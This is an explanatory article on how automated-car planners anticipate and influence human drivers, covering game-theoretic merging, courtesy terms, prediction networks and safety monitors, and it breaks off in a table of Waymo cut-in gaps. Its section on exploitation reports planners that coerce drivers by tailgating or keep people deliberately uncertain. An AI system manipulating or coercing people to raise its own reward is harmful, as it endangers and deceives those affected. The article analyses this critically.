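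Another choice is how many other people to count. In the earlier example, suppose yielding also delays four cars behind, which lose 1 unit each. The total benefit to others falls from 5 to 1, and the driver should yield only if φ is above 63 degrees. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) accounts for this by weighing a car's own delay against the extra delay it causes to traffic as a whole. *Learn2Drive* (2025) uses a larger angle in dense traffic, which makes the car accelerate more smoothly and reduces stop-and-go waves. In the simulations by Toghi and colleagues, making room slowed some cars behind, but both automated and human-driven cars still traveled farther on average than when the automated cars were egoistic.

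Zhao and colleagues gave their car a rule based on the human drivers they had filmed. The car normally drives cooperatively, at 45 degrees. It switches to −22.5 degrees if the other driver is clearly cooperative or if it has a lead of more than three seconds. In simulated left turns, this let the car accept more offers to go first. They also tested the rule in a simpler planner that estimated the other driver's angle but did not account for how that driver would react to its plan. It took smaller gaps and sometimes crashed.

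## Planning that counts on other drivers' reactions

Many planners first predict where the surrounding cars will go, then look for a trajectory that avoids them. In dense traffic, this can leave a car waiting indefinitely at the end of a ramp. If the planner predicts that every driver in the next lane will keep going, every way of merging seems to end in a collision. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) point out that the problem comes from assuming that nobody will react to the car, so more accurate forecasts don't solve it.

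In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave an automated car a model of other drivers' reactions, so it could choose the plan that works best once the other driver has responded. The table shows a simple case, with made-up rewards for the car and for a driver in the lane the car has to enter.

| | Driver brakes | Driver keeps going |
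|---|---|---|
| Car merges | Car 3, driver −1 | Car −10, driver −10 |
| Car waits | Car 0, driver −1 | Car 0, driver 0 |

If the planner assumes that the driver will keep going, waiting is better than merging. If it instead calculates the driver's best response to each option, it finds that the driver will brake if the car merges and keep going if the car waits. Merging is then worth 3 to the car and waiting 0, so the car merges, and the driver loses 1.

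For continuous steering and acceleration, the same idea becomes

u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

Here x is the current situation, u_R is the car's plan and R_R is the car's reward. "Argmax" means the plan with the highest reward. The driver's response, u_H*, comes from a second optimization inside the first:

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

R_H is the driver's reward, learned from demonstrations.

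Sadigh first described the encounter as a full game, in which neither side knows the other's reward and each can try to influence the other. That game takes too long to solve, and she doubted that people solve games in everyday driving. She therefore assumed that the human driver treats the car's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it, which makes this a Stackelberg game with the car as leader and the human as follower. This assumption also requires the driver to foresee the car's plan, which is plausible only if the plan is short.

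### Computing the plan

The planner improves a candidate plan by following the gradient of the car's reward:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the plan's direct effect on the car's reward, and the second is its effect through the driver's response. The last factor, how much the response changes with the plan, is the difficult part because the response is itself the result of an optimization. But at the driver's best response, ∂R_H/∂u_H is zero, and it stays zero as the car's plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives

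∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

Suppose the car moves r units toward the next lane and the driver there brakes by h units. The driver's reward is −h² − (r − h)², which penalizes both braking and braking too little for the car's move. The best response is h = r/2. The formula gives the same slope, 0.5, because the two second derivatives are −4 and 2.

Now suppose the car's reward is 4h − r², so it gains from the room the driver makes and loses from leaving its lane. A planner that treats h as fixed can only change the −r² term, so it keeps the car where it is. If the planner includes the driver's response, the gradient is 4 × 0.5 − 2r, which reaches zero at r = 1. The car moves over by one unit, the driver brakes by half a unit, and the car's reward rises from 0 to 1. If the car moves over but the driver does not react, the reward falls to −1.

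On the road, the planner repeats a loop:

1. Observe the current situation.
2. Compute the driver's best response to a candidate plan.
3. Improve the plan with the gradient, and return to step 2 until it stops improving.
4. Carry out the first moment of the plan, then start again.

Starting again lets the car correct a wrong prediction, provided the driver's actual response becomes visible early enough.

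### Merging ahead, blocking lanes and backing up

The planner produced maneuvers that nobody had programmed. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car merges behind a human driver if it treats them as a moving obstacle, and ahead of them if it anticipates that they will brake. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that accounting for people's reactions was also more efficient than treating them as obstacles.

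In her user study, Sadigh specified the effect that the car should have on the human driver, and the planner computed how to produce it. For each effect, she added a term to the car's reward and compared the result with a control car without that term. Ten people (two women and eight men), all with at least two years of driving experience, drove in her two-dimensional simulator.

| Effect rewarded | Car's maneuver | Participants' response |
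|---|---|---|
| Human slows down | Merged in front | Drove more slowly, measured by squared speed (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001) |
| Human moves left or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved farther left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001) |
| Human crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | Went first more often (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001) |

The effects were clear, but they are a weak test of the driver model because most drivers would slow down for a car that merges in front of them. The participants' speeds changed in the direction the model predicted but did not match its predictions exactly. Each test also involved only one human driver, and Sadigh wrote that a car on a real road would need a longer planning horizon and more emphasis on safety.

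### Who leads and who follows

The car in the merge example gets its 3 units only if the driver accepts the role of follower. If the driver commits first and keeps going, the car's best response is to wait. If both choose at once, there are two Nash equilibria. In one, the car merges and the driver brakes, and in the other, the car waits and the driver keeps going. A planner that looks for a Nash equilibrium, like the one Schwarting and colleagues combined with social value orientation, still needs a way to choose between such equilibria.

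If both sides act as leaders, each expects the other to yield and both lose 10. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes this conflict in its tests for small-scale cars. In another test, a vehicle keeps driving at 0.4 meters per second whatever the automated car does.

A planner can allow for such drivers by giving each response a probability. In the merge example, merging is worthwhile only if the probability that the driver brakes is above 10/13, or about 77 percent. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that a Stackelberg planner with the car as leader merged efficiently in simulation but needed reliable models of how followers respond.

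*Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) estimates how easily the car can influence a particular driver. The method predicts what the driver would do if the car were absent and attributes any difference from the driver's actual behavior to the car. This can mistake a driver who brakes for traffic farther ahead for one who is yielding, but the paper describes the method as a useful approximation.

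### A long game above a short plan

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object to treating the human as a pure follower, because real drivers can't foresee a plan several seconds long and may try to influence the car in turn. The researchers therefore split planning into two levels.

The upper level solves a game that covers five seconds in half-second steps. It simplifies the cars' movements by tracking only their relative position and speed and where each car is across the road. The automated car still chooses first, but at each step the human driver responds only to its current action, with probabilities from the maximum-entropy model. The software works backward from the end of the five seconds to calculate how good each situation is for the automated car, and stores the values in a table.

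The lower level plans only half a second ahead, using a realistic model of how the car moves. It adds the table's value for the situation at the end of each plan to that plan's score, so the car may accept a small loss now to reach a better position.

Fisac and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated highway with a simulated human driver. The car's reward included a preference for being ahead. In a difficult merge, the car using only the lower level passed the human but never moved into their lane. When the car started behind the human in the same lane, it accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. With the upper level added, it completed both maneuvers. One version drove up close behind the human to pressure them into changing lanes, and overtook in the other lane if they stayed.

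A longer horizon alone did not produce these results. The researchers extended the lower-level planner's horizon to two seconds and tried several starting plans, but the car still failed to overtake. When the human driver held a steady 24 meters per second, the car braked abruptly because its planner kept predicting that the human would speed up out of its way.

The main version of the lower level omits the driver-response term from Sadigh's gradient. When Fisac and colleagues restored it, the car in the difficult merge started moving over before it had passed the human and caused a collision. In other situations, the term made no difference. These were only a few simulated encounters, but they show how a planner that relies on a driver's response can cause a crash when the response comes too late. Lowering the planner's confidence in its driver model made the car more cautious, and at low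 enough settings it stayed behind instead of overtaking.

The game covers only two vehicles, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation by selecting a few surrounding road users as players. In simulated intersections, their car had fewer unnecessary waits and yields than a car using the usual method, which treats each road user as the opponent in a separate game.

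### Planning for both drivers, or for the whole road

A planner can also choose a pair of actions that works well for both drivers. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) maximized a joint reward:

R_J = αR_R + (1 − α)R_H

The selfishness factor α plays a similar role to social value orientation. The planner searches over both cars' actions together. The automated car then carries out its part of the best joint plan and uses the other part to predict what the human driver will do.

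Bansal and colleagues recruited 21 people for a task in which two cars start side by side and have to swap lanes before the road ends. Participants watched from above and steered with a keyboard. The table shows how often each driver failed to reach the other lane.

| Selfishness factor α | Human failed | Automated car failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
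| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

The car failed least often at a setting of 0.6, not when it was fully selfish. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the fully selfish planner predicted people badly because it modeled them as working toward the car's goal instead of their own. Humans also merged significantly sooner at 0.6 than at 1. But the 325 recorded trials average about 54 per setting, so the car's failure rates of 2.1 and 6.7 percent correspond to roughly one and four failed trials.

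When the planner counted only the human's reward, the car was not rewarded for reaching its own lane and often wandered. Participants nevertheless rated it the least considerate of all.

Cars can also influence drivers to benefit traffic as a whole. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) use the fact that automated cars can follow one another more closely than they can follow humans. Suppose every car is 4 meters long, an automated car keeps an 11-meter gap behind another automated car, and all other gaps are 30 meters. If half the cars are automated and the order is random, a lane holds about 34 cars per kilometer. If all the automated cars are grouped together, it holds about 41.

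To get closer to that arrangement, the automated cars first gather in certain lanes. They then slow down in front of human drivers to make them leave those lanes, and finally group together in any lane that is still mixed. For the distances above, Lazar and colleagues calculate a maximum capacity gain of about 20 percent. Under a standard traffic formula, that would cut congestion delay by about half.

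Their simulation had 20 cars on two lanes, including simulated human drivers. It achieved part of the possible gain, and came closer to the maximum when few of the cars were automated. Capacity also doesn't measure the inconvenience to drivers whom the automated cars slow down. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) similarly simulates a car that probes how fast a driver wants to go, then blocks a fast driver to make them change lanes.

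Automated cars can also influence traffic through their choice of route. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes simulations in which some automated cars took longer routes to relieve the busiest roads. Average travel time fell to a quarter of what it was in the worst case, where everyone chose routes selfishly.

### Networks that predict reactions

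A neural network can learn from recordings how people respond, without a reward function for each driver. In conditional behavior prediction, the network takes a proposed plan for the automated car as part of its input and predicts a set of likely trajectories for everyone else. The planner can then compare the predictions for different plans.

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues) describes networks of this kind developed at Waymo. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) describes another Waymo model, which represents trajectories as sequences of short movements, much as a language model represents text as a sequence of words. It can predict step by step how other road users will move as the car follows a given plan. These research results do not establish that Waymo's robotaxis plan this way.

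Conditional prediction can make an automated car overestimate the chance that other drivers will yield. In recordings, a car often accelerates into a gap because the other driver has already started to yield. Suppose drivers yield in half of all encounters, and the merging car accelerates 90 percent of the time when the other driver is yielding and 10 percent of the time when the other driver is not. Then the other driver yielded in 90 percent of the encounters where the merging car accelerated.

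But if an automated car accelerates regardless of what the driver is doing, the driver will still brake only half the time, unless the acceleration changes the driver's mind. With the rewards in the merge example, merging is worth 1.7 units if the chance of braking is 90 percent, but −3.5 if it is 50 percent. A planner that treats its own plan as evidence about the driver would use the 90 percent figure and merge.

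Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that the network should instead treat the plan as a causal intervention rather than an observation, and predict what happens if the car carries it out whatever the other driver does. They simulated a human driver and an automated car, each 15 meters from the point where their paths crossed. The human was driving at 8 meters per second and the automated car at 5, but the automated car's plan was to accelerate hard to 10. Conditional prediction indicated that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When they made the automated car carry out the plan, the human sometimes did not yield, and otherwise braked much later than predicted.

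One test for this error relies on the order of events. A driver can't react to something the car has not done yet, so the later seconds of the car's plan should not affect predictions of what the driver does earlier. Tang and colleagues applied this test to Trajectron++, an established prediction network. They divided a six-second plan into three equal parts and measured each part's contribution with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction's accuracy among its inputs. For predictions of the first two seconds, each of the two later parts contributed about a third as much as the first.

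The error came from an input that summarized the car's whole plan at once. Blocking that input reduced the contribution of the plan's later parts to almost zero. But the error can raise ordinary accuracy scores. On one measure, adding the car's plan improved predictions by 13.4 percent with the faulty input and by only 4.8 percent without it.

One remedy is to predict all road users' movements step by step, replacing the car's predicted movement with its planned one at each step. This prevents the network from basing predictions on later movements, but cues missing from the recordings can still mislead it. If drivers often pull out because someone has waved them through, and the data don't include the wave, the network may learn that pulling out makes others yield. Tang and colleagues also recommend detecting plans that differ too much from the training data for the prediction to be reliable.

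### Planners from 2026

Distelzweig and colleagues, most of them at Bosch, use this step-by-step replacement in their planner, INTERACT. The planner starts with a few different maneuvers, such as an early merge or a slow lane change, and predicts how everyone else would react to each. They call the replacement exact conditioning, but it is an intervention in Tang and colleagues' sense because the planned movements override the network's own predictions.

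The planner then improves each maneuver without running the network again. It tries many small variations, keeps the best, and searches near those in the next round. A penalty for moving too far from the original maneuver keeps the predicted reactions approximately valid. This assumes that other drivers respond to what the car appears to be trying to do rather than to its exact path. The assumption is weakest when a small change in timing determines who reaches a gap first.

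INTERACT achieved the best results so far on nuPlan and interPlan, two closed-loop driving benchmarks, with the largest gains in interactive scenes. Until then, the strongest nuPlan planners that considered other road users had assumed those users would keep a constant velocity. Planners that predicted reactions in more sophisticated ways had not driven better, partly because many of them used one network trained for both prediction and planning, and the two tasks interfered.

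Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, warn that predicting reactions to a fixed plan still makes the car the leader, and that the planner may become too aggressive because it expects others to avoid a collision. Their planner generates several possible reactions to each of many candidate plans, then rates each plan by its average performance across those reactions and its risk of collision. A plan that works only if the other driver yields therefore rates poorly when some of the predicted reactions don't involve yielding. The planner can also favor inching forward when the other driver's response is likely to settle who goes first, even without a separate reward for gaining information.

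In simulation, this planner was safer and more efficient than planners that predict before they plan. Like INTERACT, it has not yet shown these gains among real drivers, who may yield less often than its network predicts.

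## How a car can exploit the people around it

A car that plans around other drivers' reactions depends on its human response model, which predicts how a person will respond to each action the car might take. The car can gain by making other people brake, and it risks a crash if the model wrongly predicts that they will. More accurate predictions make a crash less likely, but they also make the car better at taking advantage of people.

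Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, distinguish what a person would prefer to do in an encounter from what they are able to do. A merging car may make another driver brake when they would prefer not to. If the driver would have to react faster than a human can, the cars may collide.

### When the other driver does not yield

Suppose a merge is worth 5 units to the car, a collision costs 1,000 and waiting is worth nothing. If 99.9 percent of drivers yield, the expected value of merging is

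0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ +4

If 99 percent yield, it is

0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ −5

The car breaks even on a merge when the other driver has about a 99.5 percent chance of yielding, so overestimating that chance by less than one percentage point can make a bad merge look like a good one. Such an error is hard to find by testing. If 1 percent of drivers refuse to yield, 100 test encounters still have a 37 percent chance of including no refusals.

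The planner's search makes these errors more dangerous. Suppose every available merge is unsafe because only 99 percent of drivers would yield, but the model has a one-in-ten chance of overestimating each as 99.9 percent. A planner that considers one merge will make a bad choice 10 percent of the time. If it considers ten and the errors are independent, it will do so 65 percent of the time, because a single overestimate is enough. An optimizer picks the maneuver with the highest predicted value, so it tends to select maneuvers whose value the model has overestimated.

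The model's errors are also likely to be larger for maneuvers that people seldom attempt, because the recordings contain few examples of how others respond. Tang and colleagues warn that a planner can exploit those errors. They add that road tests may not reveal the effects of overconfident predictions, because those effects appear only in highly interactive situations, which make up a small share of real traffic.

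Markkula and Dogar argue that a response model should be most accurate about the behavior that most affects the outcome. To follow another car safely, an automated car may not need a detailed model of how drivers divide their attention. But if its model leaves out occasional late reactions and hard braking, the car will not be defensive enough. A model for merging probably needs much more, including how drivers signal their intentions and respond to others' signals. Researchers have to find out separately which behaviors matter most, because training a network on recordings does not reveal this.

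The maximum-entropy model makes the usual assumption about human error, that people make worse mistakes less often. This can also be wrong, because real drivers can misjudge risks. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) compared this kind of model with a "risk-aware" one in a driving study involving a traffic light. The risk-aware model predicted drivers' choices better, particularly when those choices were poor. But both models could predict what people did when the light often turned red, so a model that works at one level of risk may fail at another.

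### Making the car pay for inconvenience

In the merge example from the previous section, the car gained 3 units by making another driver brake, and the driver lost 1. The car's reward did not include the driver's loss, so the car would have merged even if the driver had lost much more, as long as it still predicted that the driver would brake.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a courtesy term to the reward:

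R = car's own reward − λ × max(0, D)

D is how much worse off the other driver is than they would otherwise have been, and λ is the weight on courtesy. The courtesy term penalizes the car for making the other driver worse off but doesn't reward it for making them better off. The researchers base this on evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. The term differs from social value orientation, which counts the other driver's whole reward. If a driver is stuck behind a truck, the courtesy term penalizes the car only for any delay it adds.

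The table adds an option to the merge example, in which the car leaves the driver a larger gap.

| Plan | Car's own reward | Driver's inconvenience | R with λ = 0 | R with λ = 2 | R with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge close in front | 3 | 1 | **3** | 1 | −7 |
| Merge with a larger gap | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | **1.5** | −0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

With no weight on courtesy, the simulated car merged close in front of a simulated human driver, who had to brake. As the weight increased, the car left a larger gap and the driver braked less, until the driver could keep a steady speed. When the driver was going slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind. At an intersection, the courteous car waited for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left, while the selfish car turned at once and made the driver brake.

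The result also depends on what "otherwise" means. Sun and colleagues tried three definitions:

- The automated car is not there.
- The automated car does everything it can to help the driver.
- The automated car carries on as before.

The choice of definition made no difference in the lane change or the left turn, but it did when a driver wanted to turn right onto a road along which the automated car was approaching. Under the first two definitions, the driver could have turned immediately, so the car slowed down to allow it. Under the third, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the car did not have to yield and went first. None of the definitions refers to right of way, although people usually use it to decide who should yield.

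A car can also be courteous to one person by hindering another. In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the automated car's lane and a human driver was approaching in the other lane. When the car gave enough weight to courtesy toward that driver, it backed up to block the vehicle behind it, which might otherwise have pulled out into the driver's path. The researchers note that this may not be practical on real roads.

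To test whether people drive courteously, Sun and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning on 153 lane changes from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80. They used 100 of the lane changes to learn two rewards, one with a courtesy feature and one without, then tested both on the other 53. The courteous version stayed much closer to the human trajectories and left more room for the driver behind.

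The improvement was measured on new lane changes, which matters because an extra feature will usually improve the fit to the training data. It may still overstate how considerate drivers are, because the courtesy feature may partly have compensated for a weakness in the selfish version. That version measured safety by distance to other cars, much like the feature that misled the driver model in the test by Siebinga and colleagues.

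Even a reliable estimate of human courtesy would not settle how much weight a car should give it. Sun and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning reveals how people drive, which may not be what a car should optimize. They suggest that designers could make cars more courteous than people, especially when the cars carry no passengers. Courtesy also offers little protection if the car's model of how other drivers respond is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that a driver will slow down without much inconvenience, the car will rate a dangerous merge as courteous.

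### Courtesy, confidence and the time it takes

An automated car can be courteous without slowing traffic down. In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) define courtesy as not disturbing other people's plans. Their software predicts how likely another driver is to take each action, both with and without the automated car there. The closer the two sets of probabilities are, the higher the courtesy reward.

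One simulation study compared a courteous car with an egoistic one and a "confident" one, which tries to make the other driver's response as predictable as possible. Each car had to enter a roundabout where another car was already driving.

| Policy | Average distance between cars | Average time until one car passed |
|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 8.74 m | 4.63 s |
| Courteous | 10.26 m | 4.38 s |
| Confident | 5.74 m | 5.24 s |

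The courteous car sped up if it was already ahead and otherwise braked, so it was soon clear who would go first. The confident car made the other car more predictable by leaving it fewer choices. It slowed down to block a car behind it, or chased a car in front to make that driver less likely to slow down. The simulation favored all three policies because the other car knew exactly what the automated car would do.

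Wang and colleagues also estimated which policy best explained human driving at real roundabouts. At an American roundabout with stop signs, courtesy was the best explanation 49 percent of the time for drivers who were entering and 43 percent for those already inside, who had right of way. However, a driver who stops because a sign requires it can also look courteous. For drivers entering roundabouts with yield signs, courtesy was the best explanation 31 percent of the time at an American site and 14 percent at a German one. The researchers attribute that difference to culture, but they had only about 25 encounters from each of those two sites.

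### When people learn what the car is doing

A response model can become inaccurate as people learn from the car's behavior. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested this at Virginia Tech with a planner like the one described in the previous section. The planner treated every encounter as a new Stackelberg game with the car as leader. Its reward increased as the human driver slowed down, with a penalty for collisions.

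Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. Ten people drove in a simulator, while 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. By the last encounters, the online participants yielded less often than at first, except at the roundabout, possibly because they rarely yielded there to begin with. The simulator participants got farther along the road in the last encounters than in the first. They had practiced until they consistently reached expert-level scores, so better driving skill is unlikely to explain the whole change.

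The two dangers are connected because a car that benefits from a correct model of people's behavior gives them a reason to change it, which makes the model wrong. In the earlier calculation, if the share of drivers who yield falls from 99.9 to 99 percent, a planner that still assumes the old figure will keep making merges that are no longer worth the risk.

Sagheb and colleagues also warn that people may drive more aggressively if cars repeatedly merge in front of them. Their experiments show that people adapt to such a car, but not that they carry the new habits into traffic with other human drivers. Participants also met the same car many times in quick succession. On real roads, drivers may seldom meet the same car twice, but they could often meet cars running the same software, which would have much the same effect.

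The researchers' solution is to model both the driver's current strategy, such as defensive driving, and the rules by which that strategy changes in response to the car. The car can't observe either directly, so it estimates probabilities for both and accounts for how its actions now will affect the driver later.

In a second driving study, 20 people each drove 60 times with this planner, 60 with the original one and 60 with a version that added random noise to the original's actions. The new planner kept people driving more slowly than the other two did, even after 30 encounters in the same setting. It also had fewer collisions at the intersection. But participants found it the hardest to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more.

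A simpler version of the method, tested on a drone, explicitly rewarded the drone for keeping people uncertain about what it was trying to do. Eleven people repeatedly walked across its path, and it switched at random between yielding early and yielding only when someone was very close. Over 25 crossings, it spent less time backing away from people than a drone using the standard planner. Sadigh's nudging car, by contrast, acted to reduce its own uncertainty about the driver.

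### Searching for a driver who would cause a crash

Engineers can test a planner by looking for plausible human behavior that makes it fail, a process called falsification. Sadigh assumes that a driver's true reward differs from the learned one by at most δ (delta) for any trajectory. The search looks for the action that is worst for the car among those the driver might choose under that assumption.

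A driver might choose any action whose learned reward is within 2δ of the best one, because the learned reward can be δ too low for the chosen action and δ too high for the predicted one. In the merge example, the driver's reward is −1 for braking and −10 for continuing, a difference of 9, so the search would find the collision if δ were above 4.5.

To estimate δ, Sadigh asked a person to choose between pairs of trajectories. If the learned reward scores one trajectory 0.3 higher but the person prefers the other, its errors on the two must differ by more than 0.3. From 100 such answers, she estimated how large the errors tend to be and chose a δ of 0.1, at a stated confidence level of 0.74.

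In simulation, a lane change became unsafe at a δ of 0.11 and an intersection crossing at 0.025. With her estimate of 0.1, the lane change narrowly passed and the crossing failed. The lane change may still be unsafe, because her confidence level leaves a substantial chance that the error is larger. The search can also miss the worst action, and the comparisons measure what people prefer, which may differ from how they drive. Engineers can fix a weakness exposed by a simulated crash, but the car may still be unsafe if the search finds no crash.

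### Trusting the model less when it predicts badly

The car can also check its response model while driving. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) multiply the driver's reward in the maximum-entropy model by β (beta), a number that represents how closely the driver follows the model. In the merge example, the predicted chance that the driver keeps going is about 0.01 percent if β is 1 and 29 percent if β is 0.1.

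The car keeps a probability for each of three values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule. If the three start out equally likely and the driver keeps going, nearly all the probability moves to the lowest value, 0.1. The car also estimates whether the driver is acting as a leader or a follower.

These estimates control a safety monitor, which overrides the planner when the car is about to enter a situation where it might be unable to avoid a crash. A worst-case monitor guards against anything the other driver could physically do in the next two seconds. The confidence-aware monitor ignores actions to which its model gives a very low probability. As its confidence falls, it guards against more actions, until it is as cautious as the worst-case monitor.

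The table gives the override rates for a simulated roundabout, with 20 encounters for each type of driver. Neither monitor allowed a collision.

| Simulated driver | Worst-case monitor | Confidence-aware monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Responds as the model predicts | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Responds with some errors | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Ignores the automated car | 42.1 | 41.7 |

The worst-case monitor, which assumed other drivers would not cooperate, was safe but reduced the car's reward. With drivers who responded as predicted, the reward was about 28 percent higher under the confidence-aware monitor, partly because the worst-case monitor made the car abandon merges that would have worked. Trusting the model completely was worse, because a version that could not lower its confidence collided in 25 percent of encounters with drivers who ignored the car.

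Tian and colleagues also applied both monitors to 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The confidence-aware monitor flagged fewer encounters as unsafe than the other, but people still often drove in ways it would have prevented. A car that follows this monitor may therefore drive more cautiously than people do.

The confidence-aware monitor gives up some of the worst-case guarantee. A driver may behave as predicted until the last moment, and the monitor's confidence in its prediction then drops too late. Actions that are each very unlikely can also add up to a significant risk, because in the earlier example a collision is 200 times as bad as a merge is good. Even the worst-case guarantee covers only one other vehicle and assumes that the car senses it accurately.

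### Keeping an escape open

A car can depend less on its response model if it starts a merge that it can still abandon. It might move to the edge of its lane, wait to see whether the other driver slows down, and merge only if they do. Suppose the delay reduces the value of a successful merge from 5 to 4, and backing out when the driver does not yield has a value of −2. Suppose also that the car fails to back out in time once in 100 attempts.

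| Drivers who yield | Value of committing at once | Value of keeping an escape open |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| 99% | −5.1 | +3.8 |
| 90% | −95.5 | +2.4 |

If the car can back out of a merge, trying to merge remains worthwhile even if the model greatly overestimates how many drivers yield. However, the car merges more slowly and abandons some attempts, which may confuse the drivers behind. The method also fails if the car has nowhere to go back to, for example because another car has closed the gap.

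A car with a human supervisor can use handing over control as the escape. Sadigh describes a controller that works out in advance which moves by other vehicles could force it to break its safety rules. If it detects one of those moves, it alerts the driver a set number of steps before the possible failure and keeps the car safe in the meantime. Her thesis gives drivers' reaction times as 1 to 2.5 seconds, depending on the person and the task. Earlier warnings give the driver more time but lead to more handovers that prove unnecessary.

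### When influence becomes manipulation

Influence is a normal part of driving. A driver who signals or edges forward shows others what they intend to do, and the others adjust. Sagheb and colleagues count a robot's behavior as influential if it changes what a person does and increases the robot's reward, whether the person gains or loses. In their driving studies, for example, the car's reward rose whenever the participant slowed down, even if the participant was not speeding.

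A useful test for exploitation is whether the maneuver would still work if the other driver understood its purpose. A turn signal would, and so would backing up slightly at an intersection to let someone else go first, as Sadigh's car did. The unpredictable drone fails the test because its influence depended on people not working out its goal, which is close to manipulation in the everyday sense.

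A car can be open about its purpose and still exploit people. When the car in the simulation by Fisac and colleagues drove up close behind someone to make them change lanes, its purpose would have been obvious to a real driver. This is better described as coercion, since it works through the threat of a crash. So it also matters whether the other driver can safely refuse. A driver can safely ignore a car that signals from its own lane, but not one that has already moved into the gap.

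A courtesy term penalizes the car for inconveniencing others, but it does not rule out coercion. If the passenger is in enough of a hurry, the time saved will outweigh the penalty, and the planner will sacrifice someone else's time and comfort. Designers can instead set a fixed limit on how hard a merge may force others to brake, and avoid rewarding the car for keeping people uncertain. The car would then lose some of its influence as people learned to predict it, and would have to wait more often. Some people might also learn to take advantage of its caution.

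## How people treat automated cars

People can also learn how an automated car reacts to them. If it reliably brakes for anyone who moves in front of it, they have less reason to wait.

### A game of chicken at the crosswalk

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares a crosswalk to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk, the driver and the pedestrian both want to go first. The pedestrian has far more to lose in a collision, and the driver might be drunk or distracted, so pedestrians usually wait even when they have the right of way. An automated car has no such driver and obeys the law, so a pedestrian can step out whenever the car has room to stop.

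Suppose going first is worth 1 unit to the pedestrian, being hit costs 1,000 and waiting is worth nothing. If one driver in 100 fails to stop, the expected value of stepping out is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ −9

If one automated car in 100,000 fails to stop, it is

0.99999 × 1 − 0.00001 × 1,000 ≈ +1

A pedestrian should step out if fewer than about one car in 1,000 fails to stop. This argument implies that pedestrians can more easily take advantage of safer cars.

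The same reasoning applies to cyclists and other cars. Millard-Ball warns that automated cars could worsen congestion by cutting in front of one another, each relying on the other to brake. He expects them to be slow in dense city centers, where people might walk or cycle instead. Cities could respond by fencing off the roadway, or by giving streets over to pedestrians and moving drop-off points to the edge of the center.

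This prediction is based on incentives, and UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* notes that Millard-Ball had not yet tested it himself. People may also wait out of politeness or habit, or because they don't trust the car.

### Cutting in front of Waymo's cars

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for this effect among drivers in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, about 104,000 short scenes that Waymo's cars recorded in several US cities. Each scene includes a detailed map and gives the positions of the Waymo car and the road users around it ten times a second. The dataset covers 574 hours of driving, according to Wen, Jian and He (2023) in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*.

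Alhuraish and colleagues kept 25,906 scenes in which the Waymo car drove at 18 km/h or more for at least five seconds. They searched these for vehicles that moved from the next lane into the space ahead of the Waymo car, or ahead of a human driver within 75 meters of it. The gap is the distance between the rear bumper of the car cutting in and the front bumper of the car behind when the first car enters the lane.

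| Measure | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap when the car behind drove at 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
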